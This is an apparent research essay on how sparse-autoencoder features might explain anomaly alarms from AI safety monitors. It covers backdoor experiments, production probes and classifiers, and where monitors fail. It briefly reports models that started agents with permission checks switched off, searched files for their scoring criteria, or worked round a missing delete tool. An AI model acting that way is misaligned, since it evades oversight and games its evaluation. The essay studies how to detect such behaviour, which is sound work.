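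That drop is weaker evidence than it appears, because F1 falls when real cases become rare, even if the detector stays the same. A detector that catches 70 per cent of real cases and wrongly flags 30 per cent of the others has an F1 of 0.70 on balanced data, but only about 0.04 when real cases make up 1 per cent. The argument about missing features doesn't depend on the F1 figures, though, and seems sound.

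*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* suggests that the features a model computes with may not form a dictionary for its activations. If they don't, more training data wouldn't necessarily turn an SAE's features into the units the model uses.

Supporters can reply that an anomaly doesn't need its own feature to be detectable. It may activate familiar features at unusual strengths or in unusual combinations. Chen and colleagues' results support this, because their detectors caught many unsafe cases even though their SAEs were trained only on safe responses. SAID's SAEs were likewise trained only on normal pictures. A large reconstruction error can also reveal a missing feature, though an ordinary, non-sparse autoencoder might provide that signal just as well.

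An operator can also train the SAE on unlabelled live traffic, anomalies included, and use only the trusted examples to decide which features are normal. The SAE might then learn a feature for a new attack before anyone has identified it. The attack would need to occur often enough for the SAE to devote one of its limited number of features to it, so this works better against a widespread jailbreak than against a trigger that someone uses once.

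The two sides are partly answering different questions. An SAE trained on normal data can detect an anomaly that none of its features describes, so good detection results don't show whether its explanations are right. An operator can at least check for the worst case by comparing the reconstruction error with its usual size on the reference set. If the error is far larger than usual, the list of features may omit the most important part of the anomaly, however readable the feature names are.

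## How can we tell whether the right feature was named?

A readable feature name can still be the wrong one. To check, researchers can plant a known cause and see whether it appears in the explanation, reset the named feature and recompute the anomaly score, or change the feature inside the running model and watch what the model does.

| Test | What a pass establishes | How a wrong explanation can still pass |
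|---|---|---|
| Plant a known cause | The method finds causes of the planted kind | Real causes may be fainter, or several may act at once |
| Reset the feature and rescore | The score depends on the feature | Adjusting a normal variable can lower the score too |
| Change the feature inside the model | The behaviour depends on the feature | A large change can disrupt the model in general |

Planted causes and rescoring test an explanation of the score, but only a change inside the model tests an explanation of the model's behaviour. In the earlier example of a Portuguese-speaking user who extracts confidential data, the features for Portuguese would pass a rescoring test because resetting them lowers the score, but they would fail a behavioural test because the model would still leak the data.

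### Planting a known cause

The simulated sensor faults described earlier were planted deliberately, but most did not change the other variables. In a working plant, the control system reacts to a false reading, and its reaction changes other readings. Fung, Zeng and Bauer tested explanations under these conditions in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, a paper on industrial control systems (ICS) presented at a security symposium in early 2024.

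The attacks came from a water treatment system (SWaT) and a water distribution system (WADI), both in Singapore, and from a simulated chemical plant. The operators of SWaT and WADI deliberately falsified sensor readings and commands to valves and pumps. Together, the three sources supplied 156 manipulations of a known sensor or actuator.

Five detectors monitored the data. Two were statistical methods, AR and PASAD, that model each variable separately. The other three were neural networks (a CNN, a GRU and an LSTM) that predict the plant's next state from the previous 50 readings. A network's anomaly score is its average squared prediction error, so the score splits exactly into one term per variable. Earlier studies recommended ranking variables by their raw errors, and one reported success on eight of ten attacks.

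The raw error did much worse on the larger set of attacks. The last column below shows how far down the list the manipulated variable appeared on average, as a percentage of the list's length. A random order would give about 50.

| Detector | Manipulations detected | True variable ranked first | True variable in top ten | Average position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR | 128 | 8% | 35% | 38% |
| PASAD | 130 | 18% | 47% | 30% |
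| CNN | 103 | 39% | 68% | 19% |
| GRU | 86 | 30% | 72% | 14% |
| LSTM | 113 | 24% | 66% | 17% |

In one attack on SWaT, the attacker raised the reading of a chemical sensor, but the sensor's own prediction error was too small to set off the alarm. The alarm sounded more than 100 seconds later, after the rest of the plant had reacted and many other readings had drifted from their predicted values. The largest error terms then described the score accurately, but they belonged to readings other than the one attacked. A test with a planted cause therefore measures both how well a method divides the score among the features and whether the score still reflects the cause when the alarm sounds.

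Fung and colleagues also tried general-purpose attribution methods. The three best were saliency maps (which multiply each input by the gradient of the error), SHAP (which estimates Shapley values), and LEMNA (which fits a simple local model to slightly altered inputs). These methods were nearly always better than the raw error at identifying the responsible feature in an artificial test where a change to one input was the only source of error, but they did worse than the raw error on real alarms for every network.

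Timing explains much of this reversal. When the researchers gave each method the 50 readings that began exactly when the attack did, LEMNA's average position improved from about 24 per cent to between 8 and 11 per cent, while the raw error stayed between 15 and 18 per cent. Operators don't know when an attack began, so they wouldn't get this accuracy from an alarm, but the results do suggest going back over recorded data after an incident. With the same timing, LEMNA was about as good at locating attacks the networks had missed as those they had detected.

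Even with ideal timing, some causes were hard to find:

- For sensors, LEMNA's average position was about 8 per cent. For actuators with only a few settings, such as a valve that is open or closed, it was between 25 and 29 per cent. An SAE feature that is usually inactive may be closer to a valve than to a thermometer in this respect.
- When an attacker manipulated several variables at once, LEMNA's average position went from about 7 per cent to about 25 per cent.
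- In five simulated cases, Fung and colleagues replaced a sudden change with a slow drift. With the CNN, LEMNA's average position at the time of detection went from 12 to 55 per cent, which is no better than a random order.

Averaging the raw error, saliency maps and LEMNA, with extra weight on the last two for actuators, worked better than any single method. Whether the result is good enough depends on how long a list an operator will read. In a small survey, seven people who work with such systems rated a list of ten variables 4.3 out of 5 for usefulness if it missed the cause 5 per cent of the time, but 1.6 if it missed the cause 40 per cent of the time. Ranking variables by the neural networks' raw error left the cause out of the top ten in 28 to 34 per cent of detected cases.

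### Causes that don't stand out

Later studies on the same water systems have improved the methods but not removed the difficulty. Muhammad, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Where Root Cause Analysis Fails*, distinguish between leaving the true cause off a shortlist and including it but ranking it too low. In 53 of 98 faults from SWaT, WADI and a building's heating and cooling system, a shortlist of the 15 signals that had risen furthest above normal left out the true cause. In 43 of those 53, the cause's signal had dropped, switched state or stayed the same instead of rising.

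On three benchmarks built from cloud services, the same kind of shortlist contained the cause 98 to 100 per cent of the time. The faults in those benchmarks, such as an overloaded processor, push the faulty service's own measurements far above normal, and almost any method will look good on a test that contains only large increases.

Ranking was also hard. The strongest simple method put the true cause first in 21 per cent of faults on WADI, 19 per cent on SWaT and none in the building. Muhammad and colleagues then added signals for early changes and switches of state to the shortlist and had a language model reorder it, which raised the rates to only 33, 21 and 15 per cent.

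A better baseline helps more on SWaT. To test a sensor, Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, look for three normal periods in which the other sensors behaved much as they did during the alarm. They substitute the tested sensor's readings from those periods and measure how far the anomaly score falls. With one detector, the three top-ranked sensors included 54 per cent of the true causes on average, compared with 39 per cent for the best rival and 6 per cent for a standard version of SHAP. This is good evidence for baselines that preserve correlations, which the two-feature example favoured on theoretical grounds. But near-perfect detection is very little evidence that the right sensors were named, since the top three included only 57 per cent of the true causes even with the study's best detector, which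 had an AUROC of 0.990.

Waiting after an alarm can help or hurt, depending on what the operator wants to know. In the water systems, side effects accumulate and hide the manipulated sensor. *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (2026) deals instead with identifying the type of cause. In its simulated oilfield, the system mislabelled 58 per cent of attacks as equipment faults or weather when the alarm sounded, but labelled 73 per cent correctly six hours later. Side effects probably make the type of disturbance easier to recognise, even though they obscure where it began.

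### Resetting the feature and rescoring

Rescoring the input after resetting the named feature doesn't require a planted cause. It exposes explanations that don't match the detector, but it can't show which of two possible faults occurred. For example, at the point (2, 0), resetting either feature would stop the alarm. Reconstruction-based contributions are computed by rescoring, so they always pass this test, even when they identify the only healthy sensor of three as faulty.

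A more demanding version predicts beforehand how an edit should affect normal and anomalous cases. De Santis, Leo and Brambilla (2026), in *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability*, did this for a detector called PatchCore, which inspects photographs of objects for defects:

1. PatchCore converts each patch of an image into a list of numbers and finds the most similar patch in a bank of normal images. The difference between the two is the residual.
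2. An SAE with 64 features, at most four of them active on any patch, rewrites the residuals. Its features therefore describe departures from normal, whereas most SAEs describe the activations themselves.
3. GPT-5.6 Sol looks at patches on which a feature is strong and at similar patches on which it is inactive. It describes the feature and labels it an anomaly, a distractor (such as glare) or uncertain.
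4. The researchers set the distractors to zero, multiply the anomaly features by a factor of up to 5, and leave the SAE's reconstruction error unchanged. PatchCore then searches for the nearest normal patches again and computes a new score.

Without edits, PatchCore had a mean AUROC of 0.8724 over 40 object categories. The table gives the mean after editing for three ways of deciding which features count as distractors and which as anomalies.

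| How the features were chosen | Suppress distractors | Amplify anomalies | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, in the same numbers | 0.8716 | 0.8564 | 0.8545 |
| By how well each feature separates labelled images | 0.8787 | 0.8783 | 0.8811 |
| By GPT-5.6 Sol's labels | 0.8808 | 0.8819 | 0.8857 |

The random control shows that editing features helps only when the right features are chosen. But the labels added only 1.3 points, and about two-thirds of that gain could be had from the labelled images without any descriptions. The descriptions made more difference on three other categories photographed under changed lighting, positions or backgrounds, where the labels raised the AUROC from 0.607 to 0.660, while choosing features from the labelled images lowered it to 0.564.

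Randomly suppressing features lowered AUROC by less than a tenth of a point, although it zeroed around 40 of the 64 features in a typical category. AUROC is evidently not very sensitive to individual features, so De Santis and colleagues also suppressed and doubled the features one at a time. Suppressing an anomaly feature lowered scores and doubling it raised them, in both cases more on anomalous images than on normal ones. The effects of distractors did not differ significantly between the two groups. In one example, suppressing a feature described as an upside-down packet label cut an anomalous image's score by 42 per cent, but most effects were far smaller.

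These results support the labels on average but don't establish that any particular label is right, since nobody knows the true meaning of the individual features. The method also needs labelled anomalies, typically ten per category, to train the SAE and set the amplification factor. An operator facing a new kind of anomaly wouldn't have labelled examples of it.

### When the score is the model's own error

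In some monitors, the anomaly score is calculated directly from a language model's predictions, so changing a feature inside the model also changes the score. Angdembay (2026) examined detectors of this type in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* A language model learns from the daily activity records of ordinary workers in a simulated company, and a day's score is the model's average loss on that day's record. The proposed explanation was a set of five SAE features more active on days when a worker misused their access.

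Removing the five named features raised the loss on recorded behaviour by 0.0044 per token on days of misuse. Removing five other frequently active features, as a control, had almost no effect, so the model depends on the named ones. But those features had been helping the model predict the record, so removing them made the day look more anomalous, not less. The effect was also smaller on days of misuse than on matched normal days, after subtracting the effect of removing the control features. An operator who checked only whether removal changed the score would have accepted an explanation that wasn't specific to misuse.

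Choosing the control is also difficult. A good control resembles the removal as closely as possible but leaves the named features intact, so finding one requires a measure of distance. One standard measure counts changes in all neurons equally, and another counts each change relative to the usual size of that neuron's activation. The two measures lead to different controls and so to different estimates of the features' effect.

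Angdembay calculates how far the measure would have to move, in the least favourable direction, for the estimated effect to disappear. In 33 of 34 runs on seven language models, this was at most 18 per cent of the distance between the two standard measures. When Angdembay made the change and reran the models, the effect shrank by at least 58 per cent or reversed. Random changes of the same size mostly left the effect intact. A careless choice is therefore less of a danger than someone picking the control that gives the answer they want, which they cannot do if the measure is fixed before they see any results.

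### Estimating a feature's effect on behaviour

A researcher can test an explanation of behaviour directly by replacing a feature's value with its average, running the model again and measuring how the output changes. That takes one run per feature, which is too slow for the dictionaries of about 2 million features that OpenAI's researchers typically use. Attribution patching estimates every feature's effect from a single run and one calculation of gradients. Johnston and colleagues' detectors used such estimates for attention heads.

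Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, use the following version. Let L be the model's loss on a particular completion, which is high when the completion is improbable. Let a be the activation at one token, ā its average over many prompts, and g the gradient of L with respect to a. Replacing the activation's component along feature i's direction dᵢ with the average changes that component by (ā − a)·dᵢ. For a small change, the loss changes by the gradient times this amount:

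δᵢ = −(g·dᵢ) × ((a − ā)·dᵢ)

A large positive δᵢ means that the completion would become less probable without the feature's departure from average. δᵢ can also be positive because a feature is unusually weak or absent. For example, it is positive if a direction for refusal is below its average and raising it would make a harmful completion less likely. Setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing, so that test cannot detect the effect of an absence. The absence of a rarely active feature still barely affects δᵢ, just as it barely affects an anomaly score measured from the mean.

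The estimate relies on the gradient staying roughly constant between the feature's actual value and its average. Suppose the probability of a completion is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), where u is a feature's strength and its average is 0. At u = 6 the probability is 99.8 per cent, and returning the feature to its average would lower it to 50 per cent and raise the loss by 0.69. The gradient at u = 6 is only −0.0025, so attribution patching estimates an increase of only 0.015, about 47 times too small. Features that set off alarms are often at extreme values, where this error is most likely. Integrated gradients are more accurate here but take more computation.

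Dupre la Tour and Mossing first applied the method to a model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become more broadly misaligned. They sampled 35 pairs of completions, with one misaligned and one acceptable completion of the same prompt in each pair. They subtracted one completion's attribution from the other's, which removes much of what the two completions share. They then steered with each of the 100 features with the largest differences, adding or subtracting its direction as the model generated text, and used GPT-5 to grade the results.

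For comparison, they steered with the 100 features whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and a normal one. The features chosen by attribution changed the behaviour more on average, and more of them had a clear effect. The same was true in a second experiment, with 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't. The researchers conclude that the features whose activations differ most do not necessarily cause the behaviour. Most anomaly scores rank features by this kind of difference.

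The same feature ranked first in both experiments. GPT-5 described the texts that activate it most as long political arguments, but steering with it produced aggressive and incendiary writing. If an alarm had reported the first description, an operator would have looked for political content.

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) provides independent support from image models. It compares groups of channels (sets of neurons that detect the same pattern across an image) chosen by activation with groups chosen by estimated effect on the output. The network lost its ability to recognise a target class after fewer removals when the channels were chosen by effect. The paper also points out that a highly active unit may reduce the output, which can't be determined from its activation alone.

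Attribution patching needs a completion to explain, but an anomaly alarm may sound before the model has written anything. An operator could sample several answers to the flagged prompt and compare the good ones with the bad. If every answer is harmless, there is no harmful behaviour to attribute, and the operator can only explain the anomaly score.

### Suppressing the features of a backdoor

Backdoors allow a stricter test because an experimenter can switch the behaviour on and off. In June 2026, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, ran the same triggered prompts through a clean model and a copy with a backdoor. For each SAE feature they averaged the difference in activation:

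Δᵢ = average of (zᵢ in the backdoored model − zᵢ in the clean model)

They did this for three backdoors in Qwen3-8B and kept the five features that were among the ten largest differences for at least two of the backdoors. They then steered with each feature on backdoors they had not used to select the features. In each cell below, the first figure is the reduction (in per cent) in the attack's success when the researchers suppressed the feature on triggered prompts. The second is how often amplifying the feature produced the backdoor's behaviour on clean prompts.

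| Feature | Refusing harmless requests | Unsafe advice for one country | Wrong sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| F3459 | 0 / 1 | 14 / 78 | 0 / 89 |
| F25828 | 100 / 39 | 81 / 0 | 0 / 71 |
| F33881 | 44 / 11 | 79 / 13 | 96 / 76 |
| F40485 | 68 / 5 | 8 / 14 | 4 / 91 |
| F59906 | 30 / 3 | 65 / 29 | 0 / 65 |

Suppressing F25828 stopped the refusal backdoor completely, but all five features came from the same ranking by activation, and their effects range from none to total. The last column also shows why it matters to test both suppression and amplification. Amplifying any of the five features usually produced the wrong sentiment, yet suppressing four of them did almost nothing to the real backdoor. Those four can cause the behaviour, but the trigger doesn't rely on them. If F3459 were tested only by amplification, an alarm could wrongly name it as the cause.

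Mahmoud and colleagues also suppressed the five directions while a model was learning a backdoor. The success rate of a jailbreak backdoor in Qwen3-8B fell from 95 to 3 per cent, and that of the unsafe-advice backdoor fell from 89 to 2 per cent. This is stronger evidence that the directions matter, though the effect was weaker for refusals and in some other models. Steering had less effect on a backdoor inserted by editing the weights directly.

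Features that control a behaviour may not detect it reliably. A classifier trained on ten features from the jailbreak backdoor recognised triggered prompts with a mean AUROC of between 0.60 and 0.81, depending on the model. The comparison with a clean model also requires triggered prompts, which an operator doesn't have when an alarm comes from an unknown trigger. Any attack will fail if steering garbles the model's output, so a convincing test needs a control direction of similar strength and a check that the model still answers ordinary prompts properly.

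### What would a benchmark for language-model alarms need?

A benchmark would need anomalies whose causes are known at the level of features. Johnston and colleagues' models only partly meet this requirement, because their designers know that a name in the prompt switches on the faulty rule but not which features carry the rule inside the model. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) has a similar limit, since it labels steps in a transcript rather than internal features. It contains 1,140 long records of failed tasks by language-model agents, in which people have marked the decisive mistake. The best method found the exact step 24 per cent of the time.

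Evidence from industrial systems suggests that the planted causes should change several features together, because methods that locate one manipulated variable do much worse with two or more. It also suggests making some features inactive when they should be active, as with the 43 industrial causes whose signals never rose. The features should be correlated, or the test won't reveal smearing. Scoring would have to accept "the relationship between A and B broke" as a correct answer when the data can't separate A from B. A few cases should have causes that the SAE has no feature for, so that the best answer is to name none.

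No published benchmark seems to combine these. The closest is *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which generates artificial activations from known features, with correlation, hierarchy and superposition built in. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), the main version has 16,384 true features and scores an SAE by matching each learned direction to a true one. The benchmark measures whether the SAE learned the right set of features, but it includes no alarms to explain.

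A researcher could test this by generating normal activations from known features, fitting a detector to them, then raising one feature while suppressing another that normally accompanies it, and checking which features the explanation names. Correlated features would make the result harder to score. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) notes that one learned direction can resemble several true features when those are highly correlated, so even when all the true features are known, it may be unclear which one the explanation has named.

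An attribution method cannot name the right feature if the SAE's dictionary does not contain it. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three of four SAE designs explained 71 per cent of the variance in artificial activations but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features. With such an SAE, even a perfect attribution formula would usually fail. A benchmark should therefore score the dictionary and the attribution separately, as Muhammad and colleagues do with the shortlist and the ranking. It would also have to be repeated in a real language model with a behaviour that can be switched on and off, because artificial activations produce no behaviour and can only test explanations of the anomaly score.

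## What do attributions add when a monitor runs on live traffic?

Suppose a service handles a million requests a day and 100 of them are harmful. A detector that catches half of the harmful requests at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent finds 50 of them, but it also flags 49,995 of the 999,900 normal requests. The operator gets about 50,000 alarms a day, and only about one in a thousand points to a harmful request.

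These figures are invented but plausible. On LLaMA3 8B, Chen and colleagues' SAE-based detector caught 46 per cent of unsafe cases at the same false-positive rate. Misbehaviour can also be this rare. Anthropic reports in its documentation for the model Mythos 5.1 that internal monitoring caught the model starting other agents with permission checks switched off. This happened in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions, or fewer than 100 in a million.

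If a reviewer needs five minutes per alarm, 50,000 alarms are a day's work for more than 500 people. An explanation that cut each review to two minutes would still leave a day's work for about 200. To be useful at this scale, attributions have to reduce the number of alarms people read, not just the time they spend on each one.

### What do laboratories run on live traffic?

The systems laboratories have publicly described use a second automatic check to reduce the number of alarms. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that guards Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe reads the model's activations during every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier, a smaller language model that Anthropic fine-tuned to recognise harmful exchanges. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45.

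In a month-long trial on production traffic ending on 1 January 2026, the probe escalated about 5.5 per cent of exchanges and the whole system flagged 0.05 per cent. On a million requests, that would be 55,000 escalations and 500 flags. The probe raised about as many alarms as the detector in the illustration, and the second stage dismissed 99 per cent of them. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* points out that more false positives are acceptable in a first stage when an alarm leads to a closer look instead of a refusal.

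Google has deployed probes for cyber misuse in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues also tested a version in which the probe classifies the clear cases and a language model classifies the rest. Sending the uncertain 8 per cent to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars are wide. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, OpenAI's monitoring starts with a fast classifier that checks whether the content concerns biology. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that the company now monitors offline most of its internal use of AI agents.

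The probes and classifiers look for harms or subjects that someone chose in advance, so their second stages can check for the same things. An anomaly alarm does not specify what to check for, but an attribution might. For instance, a language model could be given a list of the unusual features and prompted to look for them in the transcript. As of December 2026, however, no laboratory appears to have published an account of an unsupervised anomaly detector that runs on live traffic and identifies the features responsible for its alarms.

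The closest published case is in the system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic used SAE features to search transcripts from the model's training:

1. An automated pipeline found features for a list of concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour and awareness of being tested. Researchers added other features that they had noticed during earlier investigations.
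2. For each sampled transcript, they recorded the highest value that each feature reached.
3. They flagged the transcript if that value was in the 99th percentile of a calibration set.
4. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters. The researchers removed clusters in which a feature had fired for a dull reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing a fictional character who deceives someone.
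5. They reviewed the most concerning clusters by hand.

In one transcript, the model searched the file system for the criteria that would decide its score while a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active. Because this type of alarm starts from a named feature, it needs no separate explanation, but it also can't flag anything missing from the list of features. The clustering step is also essential, because each feature is set to flag about 1 per cent of normal transcripts. If 50 features fired independently, about 40 per cent of normal transcripts would set off at least one.

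### Which uses have researchers tested?

| Use of attributions | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Reading one alarm faster | Proposed. Researchers have scored explanations but not timed reviewers |
| Grouping alarms that share features | Tested on training transcripts, with features chosen mostly in advance |
| Clearing a kind of harmless novelty all at once | Related methods tested on benchmark text and photographs, with labelled examples |
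| Routing alarms to the right specialist | Proposed |
| Turning a recurring feature into a supervised probe | A simpler version tested on a toy task |

*A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection* (Sipple and Youssef, 2022) hypothesises that explanations reduce the work people do to process a stream of anomalies. Sipple and Youssef tested three attribution methods on two real faults, one in a building's ventilation unit and one in a small aircraft's fuel system. Technicians chose the variables relevant to each fault, and the researchers divided the blame equally among them. The researchers measured an explanation's error as the average absolute difference between its attributions and those shares.

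On the ventilation unit, integrated gradients had an error of 7.5 per cent, compared with 13.1 per cent for SHAP and 13.8 per cent for LIME, which fits a simple model around the case. But the unit has 12 variables, so an explanation that attributed the anomaly to none of them would have an error of 1/12, or 8.3 per cent. Good short explanations also score badly on this measure. If three variables were relevant, attributing the anomaly entirely to one of them would give an error of 11 per cent. The results favour integrated gradients over the other two methods, but do not show that any of the three would save a technician time.

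Grouping could save reviewers far more work. Suppose the 50,000 alarms fall into 200 groups of 250 and reviewers read ten from each, or 2,000 in all. If a single campaign produced all 50 real alarms and they landed in the same group, reviewers would have about a 90 per cent chance of reading at least one. If the 50 were unrelated and landed in 50 different groups, reviewers would find only two on average. Zhong and Raghunathan similarly object that clustering activations produces meaningful clusters only when a sizeable fraction of the examples are anomalous.

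Some evidence supports clearing alarms about harmless novelty in bulk. Chen and colleagues greatly reduced false alarms on unfamiliar text by adjusting the score in each cluster, and De Santis and colleagues improved an image detector by suppressing features for glare and other distractions. Both methods needed labelled examples, and neither study used live traffic. An operator who clears a group should reset only its harmless features and rescore each case. Dismissing every case in the group would let an attacker hide a harmful request by padding it with the kind of text reviewers had already cleared.

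Routing alarms to reviewers seems the least demanding use of attributions, because the feature name only has to be roughly right. An alarm attributed to a feature for access keys could go to a security specialist, and one attributed to a feature for viruses that infect people could go to a biologist. If the access-key feature should have been labeled "passwords", the alarm would still reach the right person.

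Once reviewers have confirmed enough alarms that share a feature, they can use those alarms as labelled examples to train a supervised probe. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) tests a simpler monitor that puts a threshold on a single SAE feature. Each of its ten features signalled that a language model was about to give a particular name as the indirect object of a sentence. All ten had an AUROC of 1.00 on test prompts like the training prompts. But reading the model's output scores directly worked just as well, so the test doesn't show whether a feature would help detect a harm that the output doesn't reveal.

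### One alarm, from forward pass to reviewer

The numbers in this example are invented, but the detector works like FREQMASK-KM, which adds up how far each common SAE feature is from its average in the nearest cluster of trusted cases. A user writing in German asks a coding assistant to repair a script that installs software on a server.

The model answers the request as usual. The detector takes the 4,096 activations at the answer's last token, converts them into 16,384 feature strengths and finds the nearest cluster, which contains trusted coding requests. The score is 38 and the threshold is 31, so the alarm sounds. The next step is to rank the contributions and check how often normal traffic produces deviations as large.

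| Feature | Strength | Cluster average | Contribution | Normal requests that deviate this much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell commands | 14.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 | 1 in 12 |
| Passwords and access keys | 8.5 | 0.5 | 8.0 | 1 in 20,000 |
| German text | 6.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 1 in 40 |
| Caution or refusal | 0.2 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 1 in 300 |
| All other features | – | – | 11.0 | – |

The feature for shell commands (typed instructions to a computer) makes the largest contribution, but it deviates this much on 1 in 12 normal requests. The password feature is a much better lead because it deviates as much as it does here on only 1 in 20,000 normal requests, though that is still about 50 a day.

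Resetting either the password feature or the shell-command feature to its cluster average would stop the alarm, lowering the score to 30 or 29 respectively. Because this score is a sum, rescoring mostly gives the same information as the contributions, but it can also show whether the request would move to a different cluster. If the shell commands placed this request among the coding cases, the nearest cluster without them might be German business letters, and every contribution would change. Rescoring adds more with a full Mahalanobis distance, because resetting two features together can lower the score by more or less than their separate contributions suggest.

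If the operator has already judged German text harmless, they can reset the German-text feature. This leaves a score of 32, which is still high enough to raise the alarm, and the remaining features account for that score.

The explanation has two gaps. The four named features account for 27 of the 38 points, and the remaining 11 (29 per cent) come from small deviations in many other features. The score also leaves out the SAE's reconstruction error. Suppose this error makes up 45 per cent of the activation's squared length, compared with an average of 30 per cent in trusted cases, where it rarely exceeds 40. The reviewer needs to know this because the SAE may have no feature for the request's most important property.

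The reviewer then receives the transcript, the table, the size of both gaps and a few of the nearest trusted cases. Sipple and Youssef recommend showing a normal case for contrast, because psychology research suggests that people understand an explanation better when it covers why one thing happened instead of another. The summary would describe the password feature as unusually strong and the caution feature as unusually weak compared with trusted coding requests. It should also include a note that nobody has tested whether either feature affected the answer.

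That summary has at least two possible explanations. The user may have pasted in an expired access key and asked how to replace it, or the model may have searched for credentials that nobody gave it. The reviewer has to read the transcript to find out what happened.

### What does an explanation cost?

Supervised probes need very little computation. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2 per cent of the size of the monitored model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that a probe that reads every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

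An SAE costs more. Encoding one token's 4,096 activations into 16,384 features takes 4,096 × 16,384, or about 67 million, multiplications. A forward pass through an 8-billion-parameter model takes roughly 8 billion per token, so the SAE adds less than 1 per cent. How much this matters depends on how often the operator runs it and how large the dictionary is:

| What the SAE encodes | Cost relative to the forward pass |
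|---|---|
| The last token of a 500-token exchange, at one layer | Less than 0.002% |
| Every token, at one layer | 0.8% |
| Every token, at all 32 layers | 27% |
| Every token, at one layer, with 34 million features | About 17 times |

The last row assumes this smaller model uses a dictionary as large as the largest one Templeton and colleagues trained. A detector can also work without SAEs. Min and colleagues built a layer monitor that slowed the model by less than 0.1 per cent, but it can attribute alarms only to layers.

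The monitor needs to compute contributions only after an alarm, and it can mostly reuse numbers from the score calculation. The operator must either store the activations or run the flagged request again. At two bytes per number, one token's activations take up about 8 kilobytes, so storing one token per request takes about 8 gigabytes a day for a million requests. Storing every token of 500-token exchanges would take about 4 terabytes a day.

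Naming an SAE's features is a one-time expense. De Santis and colleagues paid about $3 to have a model describe 64 image features. At that rate, 16,384 features would cost about $770 and 34 million would cost about $1.6 million, though text features may cost more or less.

Rescoring doesn't require running the language model again, but testing a feature's effect on behaviour does. Even without controls, testing ten features for each of 50,000 alarms would add 500,000 runs, half as many as the day's ordinary traffic. The slower detector from Lyons Keenan and colleagues takes 26 seconds per input, so rechecking every alarm with it would keep about 15 high-end processors busy all day. It makes more sense to group the alarms first and run these tests on a few cases from each group.

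### When the traffic changes

An attribution describes how a case differs from the reference set, so it goes out of date when normal traffic changes. Min and colleagues' 200 trusted prompts are enough to set a rough threshold at a false-positive rate of 10 per cent, because about 20 of them lie above it. For a rate of 0.01 per cent, an operator would need 10,000 examples to expect one above the threshold. A reference set that large is hard to check by hand, and if it came unchecked from the traffic in the illustration, it would probably include one or two harmful requests.

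Length alone can cause a mismatch. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, partly because averaging over thousands of tokens dilutes a short harmful passage. Their improved probes use the highest-scoring tokens or passages instead. For an anomaly detector, taking a maximum creates the opposite problem, because a longer transcript gives each feature more chances to reach a high value by accident. An operator who flags transcripts by their highest activation should therefore compare them with trusted transcripts of similar length.

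Attributions can help diagnose such changes. If normal requests set off alarms independently, the daily total of about 50,000 would vary by only about 220, so an extra 1,000 would stand out. If most of the extra alarms shared features for spreadsheets, and the company had just launched a spreadsheet tool, the likely explanation would be new users rather than a new attack. Reviewers could check a sample of those requests and add it to the reference set.

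Updating the reference set automatically is riskier. A few harmful requests among a million barely change an average, but a detector that counts features never seen in trusted data will stop counting a feature once a single unchecked example containing it enters the set.

Adding a new kind of normal case to the reference set can also change how the same anomaly is explained. Sipple and Youssef describe an anomaly equally far from two groups of normal cases. Comparing it with one group attributes the anomaly entirely to the first variable, while comparing it with the other attributes it entirely to the second. Two identical requests a week apart could therefore get different explanations. Storing the version of the reference set with each alarm would at least let a reviewer see why.

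An operator can't assume that a test run on a model still applies after the model is updated. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic reports that the effects of individual features on behaviour often changed in the later stages of training.

Monitors can also fail without anyone noticing. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously missed eleven-month gap in a classifier. Running known test cases through a monitor every day would catch some such failures, including a detector that still raises alarms but now attributes them to the wrong features.

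### When a confident name misleads the reviewer

Almost every attribution that a reviewer reads will explain a false alarm. Suppose a feature labelled "deception" ranks near the top in 60 per cent of real alarms and only 2 per cent of false ones. It would appear in 30 real alarms a day and about 1,000 false ones. Its presence raises the chance that an alarm is real from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 34, but a reviewer who treated every such alarm as real would still be wrong 97 per cent of the time.

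The system card for Mythos Preview describes a case in which Anthropic asked the model to make a code change that involved deleting files, but a bug left it without a tool to delete them. The model emptied the files instead, and a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while it considered doing so. The label suggests misconduct, but the workaround produced a valid solution. Anthropic was still concerned, because rewarding a model for ignoring a restriction when it represents doing so as morally wrong could encourage worse behaviour later. A reviewer who saw only the label would not learn about the bug or the reason for concern.

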